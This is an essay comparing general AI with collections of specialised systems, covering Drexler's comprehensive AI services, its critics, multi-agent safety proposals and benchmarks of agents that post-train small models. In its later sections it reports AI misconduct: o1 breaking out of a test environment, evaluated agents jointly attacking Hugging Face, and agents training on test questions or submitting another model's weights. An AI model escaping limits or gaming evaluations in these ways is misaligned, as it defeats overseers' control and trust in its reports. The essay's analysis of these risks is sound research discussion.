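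Goldfeder and colleagues argue that learning speed is easier to measure than performance, because a test of performance on everything would need an endless list of tasks. That seems optimistic, since somebody must still choose which tasks to time and decide what counts as having learned them. If one robot cleans almost as well as a person after an hour, and another cleans better than a person after a week, speed alone doesn't show which is more intelligent. They also leave open what makes a task useful, though their definition depends on it.

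They doubt that language models are the way to get there, partly because errors accumulate. LeCun's formula gives the chance of getting n steps right in a row as (1 − e)^n, where e is the chance of an error at each step. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a run of a thousand steps has only about a 37% chance of being perfect. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. Sumner's rewrite succeeded because a compiler, a test suite and other copies of Claude kept catching the mistakes. The formula is therefore a better reason to give a general model specialised tools for checking its work than to give up on general models.

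Goldfeder and colleagues prefer systems that learn from unlabelled data and build "world models", internal simulations that predict the results of an action. They reject a single architecture for everything and expect to need several kinds of model working together.

Hassabis had already written on X in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence means acting well in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, and nobody claims that people have it. Hassabis uses "general" for something weaker, an architecture that could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The Decoder quotes him as calling human brains and AI foundation models "approximate Turing Machines", after Alan Turing's idealised computer that can run any program. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some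 extent. He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain were roughly a Turing machine, which they consider far from obvious, people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

A counting argument supports the claim that a general mind can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Take the rules that turn thirty yes-or-no facts into one yes-or-no answer. Writing out one such rule in full takes a table of about a billion rows (2^30), and almost none of the possible rules has a description much shorter than its table. No human could learn a typical one, but no employer would want them to, because its billion answers would be arbitrary. Actual jobs are full of patterns. A mind could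 therefore be unable to learn nearly all possible problems and still be able to learn nearly every job, which is what matters for who does the work.

Hassabis's appeal to unlimited time doesn't help much with jobs either. Given enough paper, a person could carry out the steps of a chess program by hand. But if the program examines a million positions a second and the person manages one a minute, one second of the computer's play would take the person nearly two years. His remark about inventing chess is more useful. People who could never beat a chess computer built one, and that took wide-ranging ability even though the result was a specialist.

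### Whether a fast learner is already general

A system that could quickly learn any useful job would have general intelligence as defined at the start, because that definition covers quick learning as well as existing skill. It would also be close to what Hassabis means, since his definition is about learning too. Goldfeder and colleagues nearly concede this. They admit that one common idea of generality, that human intelligence is general because a person can specialise in medicine, plumbing or chess, is closer to their own proposal than other ideas are. They also say their definition is most like that of the AI researcher François Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills and was describing human-like general intelligence. They object mainly to the word "general", arguing that no finite system can learn everything.

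The two sides therefore agree about the claim of ability more than their language suggests. They still disagree about what should happen after the learning. Suppose a general learner learns to fold proteins one day and to fold laundry the next. It could keep both skills in one network and do both jobs itself, or it could train a separate specialised model to do each job. Goldfeder and colleagues favour something like the second arrangement, in which engineers build the strongest specialists they can and connect them where necessary.

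Without a general learner, people would have to choose the tasks, collect the data and train each specialised model, as the makers of AlphaFold did. This arrangement could last a long time, and it is the most plausible version of Pinker's world of gadgets. But it depends on people remaining better or cheaper than machines at making new gadgets. Pinker asked in 2022 what economic incentive there was for duplicating an entire human. A company that pays thousands of researchers to build its models has a large incentive to automate at least their work, as Anthropic has begun to do.

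## General ability from many separate services, and whether that is safer

Eric Drexler expects machines to take over the making of new gadgets too, but he doesn't think they need a general mind for that. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a large collection of limited AI systems, some of which build the others. Together they could do any task, although no single system could do them all. Drexler calls this "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS) and thinks it would be safer than one very capable agent.

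Before he wrote about AI, Drexler worked on nanotechnology, where he argued for precise manufacturing at the scale of atoms instead of tiny machines that copy themselves. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) sees a clear parallel, since in both fields Drexler recommends something like an industry over a machine that copies or improves itself.

### From research tasks to general ability

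Drexler begins by observing that AI research and development consists of separate tasks, such as inventing training methods, designing chips, writing tests and finding out what customers need, and that nobody has to be good at all of them. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate these too. Each task a laboratory automates speeds up its work on automating the rest. Yudkowsky describes similar feedback, but in Drexler's account it runs through a laboratory's whole set of tools, and no system has to rewrite itself. In 2019 Drexler could already cite programs that searched for better network designs and training rules, although people still had to choose what those programs searched through.

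Drexler then says that the purpose of AI systems is to provide services, meaning tasks performed for a client, who may be a person or another program. His standard example is translating a text. The job is bounded, because it uses limited resources and has a definite end, but the system that does it can still know a great deal. Knowing chemistry, for example, helps with translating a chemistry textbook. Drexler imagines a translator with superhuman knowledge of psychology, history and engineering that uses all of it only to produce a better translation.

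The argument depends mostly on the idea that developing new services is itself a service. When a client asks for something that no existing system can do, development services design, train and test one that can. Drexler equates general intelligence with this open-ended ability to produce new abilities. A development service can build a new system without changing itself. Development services can also improve one another, which Drexler describes as "loopy, not infinite".

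This works only if learning can be separated from skill. The two are hard to separate in people, but Drexler points out that an expert who took a drug that blocked new memories could still solve difficult problems. Software companies routinely separate them by training a model, freezing it and shipping it. A fleet of self-driving cars can send its records to a central developer, which learns from millions of miles of driving a day and sends back a new version. Goldfeder and colleagues measure intelligence by how fast a system learns, but in Drexler's scheme the finished product may not learn.

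Together, the services could eventually cover every task. Drexler says the "C" (comprehensive) in CAIS effectively means the same as the "G" (general) in AGI, so anyone who thinks an AGI could offer something extra has either misunderstood the model or doubts that it would work. This is fine as a definition, but it can't show that a complete collection of services would be as cheap or as good as a single agent, which is what his critics mostly dispute.

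### One request, many services

Drexler lists the work that goes into meeting a new request, from interpreting it to upgrading the finished product. His list fits well when, for example, a hospital manager asks for the wards to be clean by seven every morning.

A service that interprets requests would start with questions, such as whether "clean" means free of visible dirt or free of dangerous bacteria, and whether machines may enter a room while the patient is asleep. A service that predicts what people would approve of might flag that families will object to a noisy robot beside a dying relative. Design services would then propose several plans, perhaps including one to hire two more human cleaners. Rival services would check each plan for faults, such as a wet floor in front of an emergency exit, and the manager would then choose a plan.

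Most of the chosen plan would use services that already exist, such as self-steering floor scrubbers. If no machine on the market could disinfect bed rails, a development service would train a model for that job, test it in a simulated ward and then in an empty real one, and release a fixed version. Each night a scheduling service would send the machines to the right wards, and a monitoring service would check the results against bacteria samples. After a few months the developers could pool records from forty hospitals and send all of them a better version.

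The manager wants a clean hospital, but no part of the system needs to have that aim. The bed-rail model finishes a rail and stops. The scheduler comes closest to having the aim, since it must track the whole building night after night and direct the other machines. Drexler allows for services that coordinate others, and for one that presents the whole collection to the user as a single assistant. The manager might therefore wrongly believe that one mind was doing the cleaning.

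### Why bounded jobs might be safer

Bostrom made famous the worry that an agent with an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible, would have reasons to stop anyone switching it off and to acquire more computers. Both would help with almost any goal. Drexler responds by drawing on another of Bostrom's claims, that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any goal. He infers that a very intelligent system can have a small goal with a deadline. For example, a translation system that has to finish one page by noon gains nothing from owning more computers next year.

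He adds that strong optimisation narrows what a machine can do. A race car, for example, can't carry a busload of passengers. If developers penalise an AI system for the computing power it uses and for its side effects, training should remove abilities that the task doesn't need, including the ability to make elaborate plans. This depends on developers noticing the side effects and penalising them heavily enough, and on unused abilities taking a lot of computing power to keep.

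Separate services can also check each other, as the rival designers did in the hospital. Drexler objects to treating a group of AI agents as one big agent, because a client who distrusts one member's plan can ask a competitor. The services might collude, but he thinks developers can make that difficult, for example by using fixed models that cannot negotiate or adapt to one another. Developers could also restrict a service without understanding how it works inside, by limiting what it learns about, keeping it small, and restarting it from the same saved state after each job so that it retains no memories.

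Drexler expects people to keep the largest decisions for themselves. A self-driving car has to brake before a human could approve it, but people choosing a company's strategy for next year have time to consider the options. An AI system that could choose a good strategy could also suggest good options to them. He therefore sees little competitive pressure to hand strategy over to AI.

If services can do whatever a single powerful agent could, there is also less reason to build the agent. Drexler still thinks somebody probably will unless others prevent it, because so many people want to achieve AGI. He hopes that by then the world will have superhuman security services to contain it. But the same services could build a dangerous agent for anyone who asked, or help criminals, and interacting services could begin to behave like an agent that nobody had designed. Drexler discusses these dangers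 in a section of his report. He claims only that services would give people more time and better defences, not that they are safe.

### Whether the jobs stay separate

Ngo partly agrees. He finds it plausible that services will replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system. For instance, a model might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding the law as they do. But he thinks powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into anything that could compete with a unified agent.

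Many complex tasks don't divide neatly. To write his essay, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on a lot of background knowledge. He can't see how to split this between a service that understands ideas and a service that writes essays. He allows that a good AI might have parts, but he objects to requiring parts that people can specify or even understand, since networks that learned their own internal divisions were already beating hand-divided designs in 2019. Without that requirement, he says, we could call each lobe of the brain a service, and the combination would be as unsafe as ever.

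Cleaning is much easier to split into separate tasks than essay-writing, because a robot can disinfect a bed rail without knowing the reasons behind the schedule. Ngo's objection is therefore strongest for work such as management and research. Unfortunately, a superintelligence would have the most influence in those jobs.

Even when a job can be split among separate services, doing so may waste effort. People reuse most of the same mental faculties from one task to the next. If the scheduler, the interpreter and the bed-rail robot all have to understand what a nurse says, it may take less work to build that understanding once and share it. Ngo thinks a shared system would be more efficient still if it could pick up new tasks as quickly as a person does, without retraining. He says such a system would be the sort of AGI that people usually worry about.

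Ngo also worries about the system that combines the services. It would need broad knowledge of the world and would have to carry out and monitor plans over long periods, so its job would no longer end soon or at an obvious point. Scheduling cleaners probably doesn't need superhuman planning, but running a whole hospital might. Ngo imagines a chief executive who can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or on how another AI carries it out. The company would no longer need the executive, and might then give the combined system a goal like maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and thinks it more relevant than other threats.

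Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services. If so, they disagree about whether a divided overseer could keep up with an undivided one. Sumner's rewrite of Bun is weak evidence for Drexler's view, since the job got done even though none of the 64 copies of Claude saw the whole project. But a human, Sumner himself, kept track of the whole project, so it had an undivided overseer.

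Ngo concedes that a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent, but he still thinks safety researchers should concentrate on the agent. If the agent carried a 50% risk and the services a 5% risk, cutting the agent's risk by a tenth would remove 5 percentage points, while cutting the services' risk by nine tenths would remove 4.5. His percentages are illustrative, and the conclusion would change if the risk from services turned out to be much easier to reduce.

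### Whether competition removes the people

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues against the idea that AI will only advise. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, had suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. Gwern replies that people really want to be driven to their destination, not given directions.

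A human who approves every step also becomes the slowest part of the process. If approval takes nine minutes of a ten-minute job, an infinitely fast machine saves only one minute. The human may also eventually stop adding anything. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves. Later, players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

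Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than advisers, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. Suppose a robot arm has to learn to grip a cup. A large set of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a model trained only on those movements would learn very little. A robot that tries its best guess, observes the result and tries again can improve. AlphaGo became superhuman in the same way, by playing Go.

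Gwern uses "tool" to mean a system that only supplies information, so a self-steering floor-scrubber and AlphaGo are both agents, even though each can do only one job. Competition could therefore turn every tool into an agent and still leave the world full of specialists. Drexler doesn't object to agents with bounded jobs. Gwern's argument is a stronger challenge to Drexler's expectation that people will stay in charge, but it applies mostly to fast, repetitive decisions, which Drexler was already willing to hand over.

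There are also incentives to loosen the limits on each job. Gwern thinks a system can do more as it gains control over more of its surroundings. A scrubber that could open doors, order detergent and move patients' appointments would probably clean more efficiently than one that had to wait in the corridor. A hospital might grant these permissions one at a time, each for a sensible reason, and end up with something close to a general agent without deciding to build one.

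More recently, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky's co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that laboratories are trying to make their AIs act like agents because users want them to. It also mentions a case in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This is a problem for Drexler's argument, because o1 had a bounded job and went beyond its limits to finish it. A single episode doesn't show how common such behaviour is, but an AI with another kind of bounded job, such as a translator with a noon deadline, could also cause trouble before its time was up.

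### What language models changed

Drexler's report appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2. Developers now usually start with a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, and adapt it to many jobs. A reader of the report could easily picture companies training a separate model from scratch for each job instead.

Adapting one foundation model to many jobs changes the economics of automation. Suppose there are a thousand jobs, and training a model from scratch costs $1 billion for each. Automating them all would cost $1 trillion, and companies would probably start with the most profitable jobs and take a long time to reach the rest. Now suppose a single foundation model costs $100 billion, and adapting it to each job costs another $10 million. The total falls to $110 billion, and companies spend $100 billion of it before they automate anything.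 After that, they could automate the thousand jobs quickly. These figures are invented, but if real costs followed the same pattern, automation would come in one large step rather than the many small ones Hanson expected. A few companies would also supply the models underlying a huge variety of services.

Foundation models also weaken the comparison with buses and race cars. A translation service built on a general model has many abilities that translation doesn't need, because adapting the general model was cheaper than training a translator from scratch. Developers can remove some of these abilities by distilling the model into a smaller one, which costs less to run. But since their aim is to save money, they might keep a dangerous ability that adds little to the running cost.

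Drexler revisited his forecast in 2023. He acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems behind specialised services, whereas language models had shown that a single technology could translate, write code and answer medical questions. In 2019 he had also argued that packing every ability into one agent would make the engineering harder for no clear benefit. By 2023 he thought language models had weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively. He thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that people would probably develop them. He also found it far from reassuring that a language model can play a character who seeks power, whether or not seeking power is rational.

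He kept the rest of the model. He argued that general ability makes specialisation easier, because developers can adapt a general model to a particular job with further training or even just instructions. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than a group of focused ones. He now expected the main threat to come from people using AI recklessly, maliciously or to gain power.

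His revised account explains today's AI products better than the original did, but it gives up some of the safety. In the hospital of 2019, each service was safe partly because of what its model could not do. A model that never learned to plan can't carry out a plan to deceive the manager, whatever its instructions. If a single general model now serves as interpreter, scheduler and critic, it might be able to, so the hospital has to rely on the model's training, instructions and permissions to limit it.

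### A general intelligence that nobody built

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Google DeepMind, examines the safety of a world much like Drexler's. It suggests that general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that each fall well short of it. In its example, four agents write a financial report that none of them could write alone. One agent takes on the job and sends another to look for news and company filings. A third extracts the figures, a fourth runs the analysis, and the first puts the results together.

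Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler as a forerunner, but his services are developed through a deliberate process that tests each one before release. A patchwork of agents could form unplanned as companies connected their agents to one another, without anyone necessarily testing the whole. A better orchestrator, the model that splits up a job and assigns the parts, could suddenly make the network much more capable even if the other agents stayed the same. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want overseers to look for groups of agents that, across a wide enough range of fields, routinely solve problems no member could solve alone.

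The idea that a patchwork would come first assumes that single models will stay limited for some time. Tomašev and colleagues support this by noting that most models could not handle software tasks that take a person three hours. The best models have since gone well beyond that, so a single model might reach general ability first. But Tomašev and colleagues say their proposals would matter even then, because general systems would also have to deal with each other.

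Some of the dangers come from how agents interact. When many agents contribute to a harmful result, it can be hard to say which agent or owner is responsible. Agents may also collude without communicating. Economists have found that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level just by watching the market. Drexler's fixed models could not learn to do this while in use, but many commercial agents will probably adapt as they work. Safer agents may also lose business, because safety checks take time and computing power.

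Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: rules for the markets in which agents trade, minimum standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and outside regulation. For example, every agent would have an identity that leads back to a legal owner, and its registered role would determine which data it could use. An agent that took on risky work might have to deposit money, which it would forfeit if it caused harm. If activity became erratic, automatic circuit breakers would slow it down or stop it.

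They argue that such a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe what passes between agents more easily than they can interpret what happens inside one. This is a reasonable hope, but as they acknowledge, many of the safeguards don't fully exist yet. They also warn that a powerful company, or the patchwork itself, might capture the central machinery that the safeguards require and turn the protections off.

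Several layers protect much better than one only if they tend to fail at different times, a condition Tomašev and colleagues state. Suppose each of four layers misses one harmful action in ten. If the misses are independent, one in ten thousand gets past all four, but if the same flaw causes every miss, one in ten still does.

Services built on the same model are more likely to share flaws. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents may be copies of one base model, which they consider an advantage for coordination because copies are less likely to work at cross purposes. But a critic with the same training as the designer may have the same blind spots. Buying the two from different companies won't help much if both adapted the same foundation model.

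The number of agents in a system is therefore a poor guide to how many will act independently or restrain one another. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined in, although the evaluation was supposed to keep them isolated from each other.

Whether specialisation lowers the risk of catastrophe depends largely on the kind of specialisation. A model that has learned only about bed rails can do little harm elsewhere, and a robot without arms can't take drugs from the pharmacy. Giving different roles to copies of one general model protects people much less, because a new instruction can change the roles and a shared flaw affects every copy. Ngo is probably right that bounded services would be less dangerous than a unified agent with open-ended goals, but nobody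 can yet test this at superhuman levels of ability. A hospital that wanted independent checks would have to buy its scheduler, critic and monitor from developers who don't share a base model, which would probably cost more without improving routine cleaning.

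## The case for a general mind that builds and uses specialised tools

The manager who buys a scheduler and a floor scrubber for the hospital is using general intelligence to choose specialised tools. A superintelligence might do the same, because using a tool often takes fewer resources than doing the job directly, or gives a better result. If nobody sold a suitable tool, the superintelligence would design one. Drexler's original scheme spreads this work across many separate services, whereas here one general mind understands the whole job and decides what to buy or build.

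Demis Hassabis takes roughly this position. In his reply to LeCun, he stressed how much the brain can learn. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), Hassabis and Manyika add that people can also build tools and machines to help them gain knowledge. Before Google released Gemini, The Decoder reported Hassabis's opinion that using specialised tools for different tasks could be essential to reaching AGI.

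### A mind that could invent AlphaFold

The most detailed argument for this view is *Response to Blake Richards*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Richards, who studies brains and AI at McGill University, had said on a podcast that no system would ever do everything people might want. His examples included predicting protein shapes, managing traffic, manufacturing new materials and chatting about a visit from your grandmother. Like Goldfeder and colleagues, he relied partly on the no-free-lunch theorem.

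Byrnes replies that a general machine only has to build a system that folds proteins, not fold them itself, and the same goes for traffic, materials and conversation. Folding proteins and directing traffic share almost no skills, but working out what kind of system would do each job, and then building it, takes many of the same skills. So if you asked an AI as general as a competent person to fold proteins, it would download AlphaFold. If AlphaFold didn't exist, it would start reading textbooks and try to invent it.

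Byrnes asks whether the young John von Neumann, given a scientific library, a computing cluster and thirty years, could have built a state-of-the-art protein-folding system. He answers "maybe", and says the same about a robot traffic guard and a factory for new materials. Thirty years per tool is slow, but an AI could copy itself and work on all three at once. If it also thought a hundred times faster than von Neumann, it would do thirty years of thinking in less than four months. It could also train another AI to do tasks it did poorly, such as writing advertisements.

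A general mind would also need data to build a tool like AlphaFold. Hassabis told Manyika that AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 protein structures, which biologists had worked out over thirty or forty years with electron microscopes and other expensive equipment, and that this was "just about enough". Even if von Neumann had understood modern neural networks in 1950, he would have had almost no data to train one on, and thinking faster wouldn't have produced the measurements. A general mind might be able to build the microscopes too, but it would still have to wait for results.

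The toolmaker could also be something of a specialist. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* gives an example in which a mind's power is the product of its scores on three kinds of intelligence. A balanced mind with scores of 10, 10 and 10 has a power of 1,000, while one with 20, 20 and 5 has 2,000 and one with 100, 5 and 5 has 2,500. If all three took the same effort to build, the most lopsided would be the best choice. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether such minds would take equal effort, but the best toolmaker might well be a brilliant engineer that was mediocre at conversation. Byrnes's argument could still hold, since engineering alone is useful for an enormous range of jobs.

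### Whether specialisation is a minor detail

Anyone who accepts this argument can treat specialisation as a minor detail and ask only who designs and directs the tools. Byrnes comes close to this. Richards had mentioned that a society can be good at both art and science because different people do each, and he wondered how far anyone would call that an AGI. Byrnes absolutely would. For him, the standard example of AGI is a system that calls on many tools and other AIs, and builds more when it needs them. A list of jobs that the central model can't do itself would then be a poor guide to what it could get done through those tools and AIs.

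He seems right on questions about power. A hostile superintelligence that needed a separate, narrow program to design a virus wouldn't be much less dangerous if it could write that program and decide when to run it.

But designing a tool doesn't necessarily mean directing it. A superintelligence might design a floor scrubber, sell ten thousand of them and have no say in which floors they clean. It might also depend on tools that other companies own and could switch off. In either case, specialisation affects who has control, as well as how much the work costs.

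### Adam Smith's reasons, applied to copies

People specialise for reasons that may not apply to machines. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described a workshop where ten men divided up the work of making pins and together produced about 48,000 a day. He thought that none of them could have made even twenty working alone. He explained that workers get better at a task they repeat, lose no time switching to another, and are more likely to invent machines that save labour. His example is a boy whose job was to open and shut a valve on a steam engine. The boy tied a string from the valve to another part of the machine so that the valve worked by itself and he could go and play.

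Once software can copy skills, the need for practice is a much weaker reason to specialise. A surgeon who takes up plumbing has less time for surgery, and the next surgeon still has to learn the trade from the beginning. A model can learn both trades, and every copy of it starts with both skills. Copies also lose little by switching between tasks, although a robot still has to move to the next job and change its tools.

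In Smith's workshop, dividing the labour led to the invention of new machines. A general mind, by contrast, could design a machine without having spent years on the task, although it might need records of the work to see where a machine would help.

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy added coordination costs to this account in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992). In their model, people gain from learning a narrower skill because they can use it for more of their working hours. But dividing work more finely raises coordination costs, since specialists may misunderstand each other or fail to deliver. Being able to copy an AI reduces the gain from specialising, but if AI also lowers coordination costs, it could favour dividing work more finely than people do. Coordination costs won't fall to zero, as Sumner discovered when copies of Claude sharing a folder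 undid each other's work.

Learning doesn't change how well a machine's body suits its job. A machine with a wide brush and a full water tank can cover more floor than a humanoid with a mop, however well trained the humanoid is.

Running a large model also takes more computation than running a small one, regardless of what either has learned. A typical language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each word, or piece of a word, that it produces. If a model with a trillion parameters uses all of them each time, it does about 250 times as much arithmetic as a model with four billion. The extra arithmetic is wasted if the small model is good enough at the task, such as sorting invoices. This is why Patel expects even his all-seeing executive to use smaller, specialised copies.

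### When a specialist pays for itself

A specialised tool saves money on each task, but somebody has to build it first. It pays for itself if

tasks × (generalist's cost per task − specialist's cost per task) > cost of building the specialist.

Suppose a general model sorts an invoice for $0.10, and a small dedicated model that costs $90,000 to build does it for $0.01. The dedicated model saves $0.09 per invoice, so it breaks even after a million invoices. A small shop should therefore keep using the general model, while a national tax office should probably build the dedicated one.

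Better general AI can strengthen or weaken the case for specialised tools, because it might make them cheaper to build or make the generalist cheaper to run.

| Situation | Generalist, per task | Specialist, per task | Cost of building | Tasks to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $0.10 | $0.01 | $90,000 | 1,000,000 |
| AI makes building cheaper | $0.10 | $0.01 | $900 | 10,000 |
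| Generalist gets cheaper to run | $0.02 | $0.01 | $90,000 | 9,000,000 |
| Both | $0.02 | $0.01 | $900 | 90,000 |

When both happen in this example, the specialist pays for itself much sooner than it did at the start, because the cost of building it has fallen a hundredfold and the saving on each task only ninefold. Other figures could reverse the result. If the generalist's cost per task fell to $0.01, for example, the specialist would never pay for itself.

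The cost per task should include the cost of fixing mistakes. If the dedicated model makes one extra error in every hundred invoices, and each error costs $5 to fix, its cost per invoice rises from $0.01 to $0.06. From the same starting point, it then has to process 2,250,000 invoices to break even.

An office that processes 100,000 invoices a month would need ten months to reach a million, and a cheaper general model might come out before then. But that model might also build a better specialist, so waiting isn't always wise.

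*Orthogonality is expensive*, a summary of an essay by the blogger Beren, applies similar reasoning to whole AI systems. It argues that full generality takes too many resources to be practical, so every design gives up some of it to perform better on particular problems. The steepness of this trade-off would then determine whether the future holds one general system, several, or many highly specialised ones. The break-even rule suggests a mixture, however steep the trade-off. A job that comes up twice a year isn't worth a dedicated model unless building one takes almost no resources, while a job that comes up a billion times a year can justify one even if it saves very little each time. A general mind that minimised its resource use would therefore give common jobs to specialists and do the rare ones itself.

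### AI agents that train small models

Researchers have begun to test how well general AI can build specialists. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on post-training, the further training that turns a language model that has only learned to continue text into a useful assistant. AI companies normally give this job to teams of experts. Each agent had ten hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, to improve one raw model's score on one test. The models had between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

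The agents could search the web and choose their own data and methods, but got no starter code. They were not allowed to train on the test questions, alter the test or hand in a different model. Four raw models and seven tests made 28 combinations. The tests covered school and competition mathematics, science, programming, health advice, creative writing and function calling, which means turning a request into a correctly written command for another program.

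In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a raw version of Google's Gemma model to write short programs. Gemma solved none of the first 20 problems. The agent found training data online, wrote a filter to remove anything that resembled the test, and started training on 203,178 examples. The job timed out after almost six hours, when it was 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, and Gemma scored 29%. With 48 minutes left, the agent trained Gemma again on 30,000 examples, and it scored 37%. The agent's Claude usage cost $4.62.

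*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports newer results on the same benchmark, including results for its own system, which runs on the model GLM-5.2. The scores below are averages over the four small models, and the overall score gives more weight to tests on which companies' own post-training helps less.

| Who did the post-training | Overall | Function calling | School maths | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
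| Nobody (raw models) | 7.5% | 1.5% | 20.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 75.9% | 41.0% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% | 94.4% | 69.5% | 26.4% |
| TrainExplorer | 39.0% | 92.0% | 78.5% | 34.7% |
| The models' own developers | 51.1% | 85.0% | 87.0% | 70.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent Rank and colleagues tested. Its overall score is less impressive than it looks, because the raw models reached 18.1% without training when the prompt included a few worked examples. Much of the agents' early progress could therefore have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format. Rank and colleagues expected scores around 30% to be fairly easy to reach this way, and thought getting near 50% would probably take harder methods.

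The agents did best at function calling. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma to a score of 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. An agent also trained another small model, SmolLM3, to 91%, compared with 84% for its developer's version. The developers had far more computing power, but they were also training their models to chat, reason, write code and behave safely, while an agent could spend all ten hours on one skill. In both cases, a general AI built a small specialist that beat a more general model of the same size at one job, as Byrnes would expect.

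That 89% needs some caution, because GPT-5.1 Codex Max often cheated on this test. The file labelled as training data contained the test questions, and the agent frequently trained on them anyway. Rank and colleagues used another AI model to look for cheating and replaced the score of any run it caught with the raw model's score, but they admit it may have missed some. The checking model also raised 12 flags over 84 runs by Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi K2.5 gave up on one raw model and submitted the developer's finished version instead. Someone who commissions a specialised tool from an AI should therefore test it on examples the AI has never seen, and count that testing as part of the cost of building it.

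Even so, building a specialist can cost very little. The chip time for each trained model came to $30 at most, and an agent like the one that trained Gemma to program would add $5, for a total of about $35. At a saving of $0.09 per task, the specialist would break even in fewer than 400 tasks. This assumes the first attempt works and leaves out the final testing. If failed attempts and testing made building fifty times more expensive, the specialist would still break even in fewer than 20,000 tasks.

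People still did part of the toolmaker's job, since they chose the skills and supplied the tests. A company with a million invoices would first have to notice that they were worth a dedicated model and decide what counted as sorting one correctly. PostTrainBench measures only the training that follows, where the gap between the best agent and the developers shrank from about 28 points to 12 between the two sets of results. The newer agents beat the developers' average at function calling, but TrainExplorer gets only half the developers' score in creative writing.

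*TrainExplorer* also reports that a general model built better specialists when its own copies had specialised roles. Left alone, an agent tends to pick a familiar training method and keep adjusting it, often changing several things at once, so it can't tell which change helped. TrainExplorer starts with a planner that looks for methods in a library of more than 300 research papers. One agent then proposes an experiment, another runs it and a third judges the result. Each experiment changes only one part of the process. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7% when it ran in Claude Code, an ordinary coding program, and 39.0% in this arrangement. In tests on the smallest raw model, removing the planning lowered the score from 37.8% to 32.5%, and allowing several changes at once lowered it to 34.2%.

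Other developers have tried to improve the toolmaker's equipment or skill. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes DataMaster, which organises an agent's search for training data, and ANDES, which helps the agent generate data. RSI-Dojo itself produces practice tasks so that a model can learn to do post-training well with less outside help, which would make it a specialist in building other specialised models.

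An ordinary computer program can be cheaper to run than any small model, because using it requires no AI once it has been written. Rank and colleagues summarise several tests in which AI writes or improves such programs. In AlgoTune (2025), language models made numerical programs moderately faster but found no new algorithms. AlphaEvolve (2025), which improves programs through a process modelled on evolution, discovered new ones. In a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, the best agents achieved only 46% of the speed-up that people had managed, even with hints. Modest gains like AlgoTune's can still be valuable, because a company can run a faster program a billion times after a model writes it once.

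## Whether generalists outperform specialists

How often a general mind would need specialised tools depends on how often specialists do better work or cost less. People who expect specialists to outperform generalists, such as Goldfeder and colleagues, often cite the "no free lunch" theorem. The theorem proves much less than their argument requires, and tests comparing the two have had mixed results.

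### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997. It concerns search. Take a finite set of possible solutions, each with a score, and a method that tries them one at a time without repeating itself. A "problem" is any assignment of scores to solutions. For any two methods a₁ and a₂, any number of tries m, and any sequence of scores d,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

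where both sums run over every possible problem f. In other words, if every problem counts equally, all methods are equally likely to come across any given run of scores. Their average performance is therefore the same, whatever measure you calculate from those scores.

Suppose each of three closed boxes either holds a prize or is empty, which makes eight possible arrangements. Someone who always starts on the left finds a prize on the first try in four of the eight, within two tries in six, and within three tries in seven. Someone who starts on the right, or follows an elaborate plan, gets the same results.

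Wolpert proved similar results for learning, in which only predictions about cases outside the training data count. His *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) compares this to counting only the boxes that a searcher hasn't opened yet.

The no-free-lunch theorems don't favour specialists, although *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that people often cite them to argue that every method must be designed for a particular domain. Averaged over all possible problems, a specialist does no better than random guessing either. A method can beat guessing only if its assumptions fit the problems it is applied to, and the theorems don't require those assumptions to be narrow.

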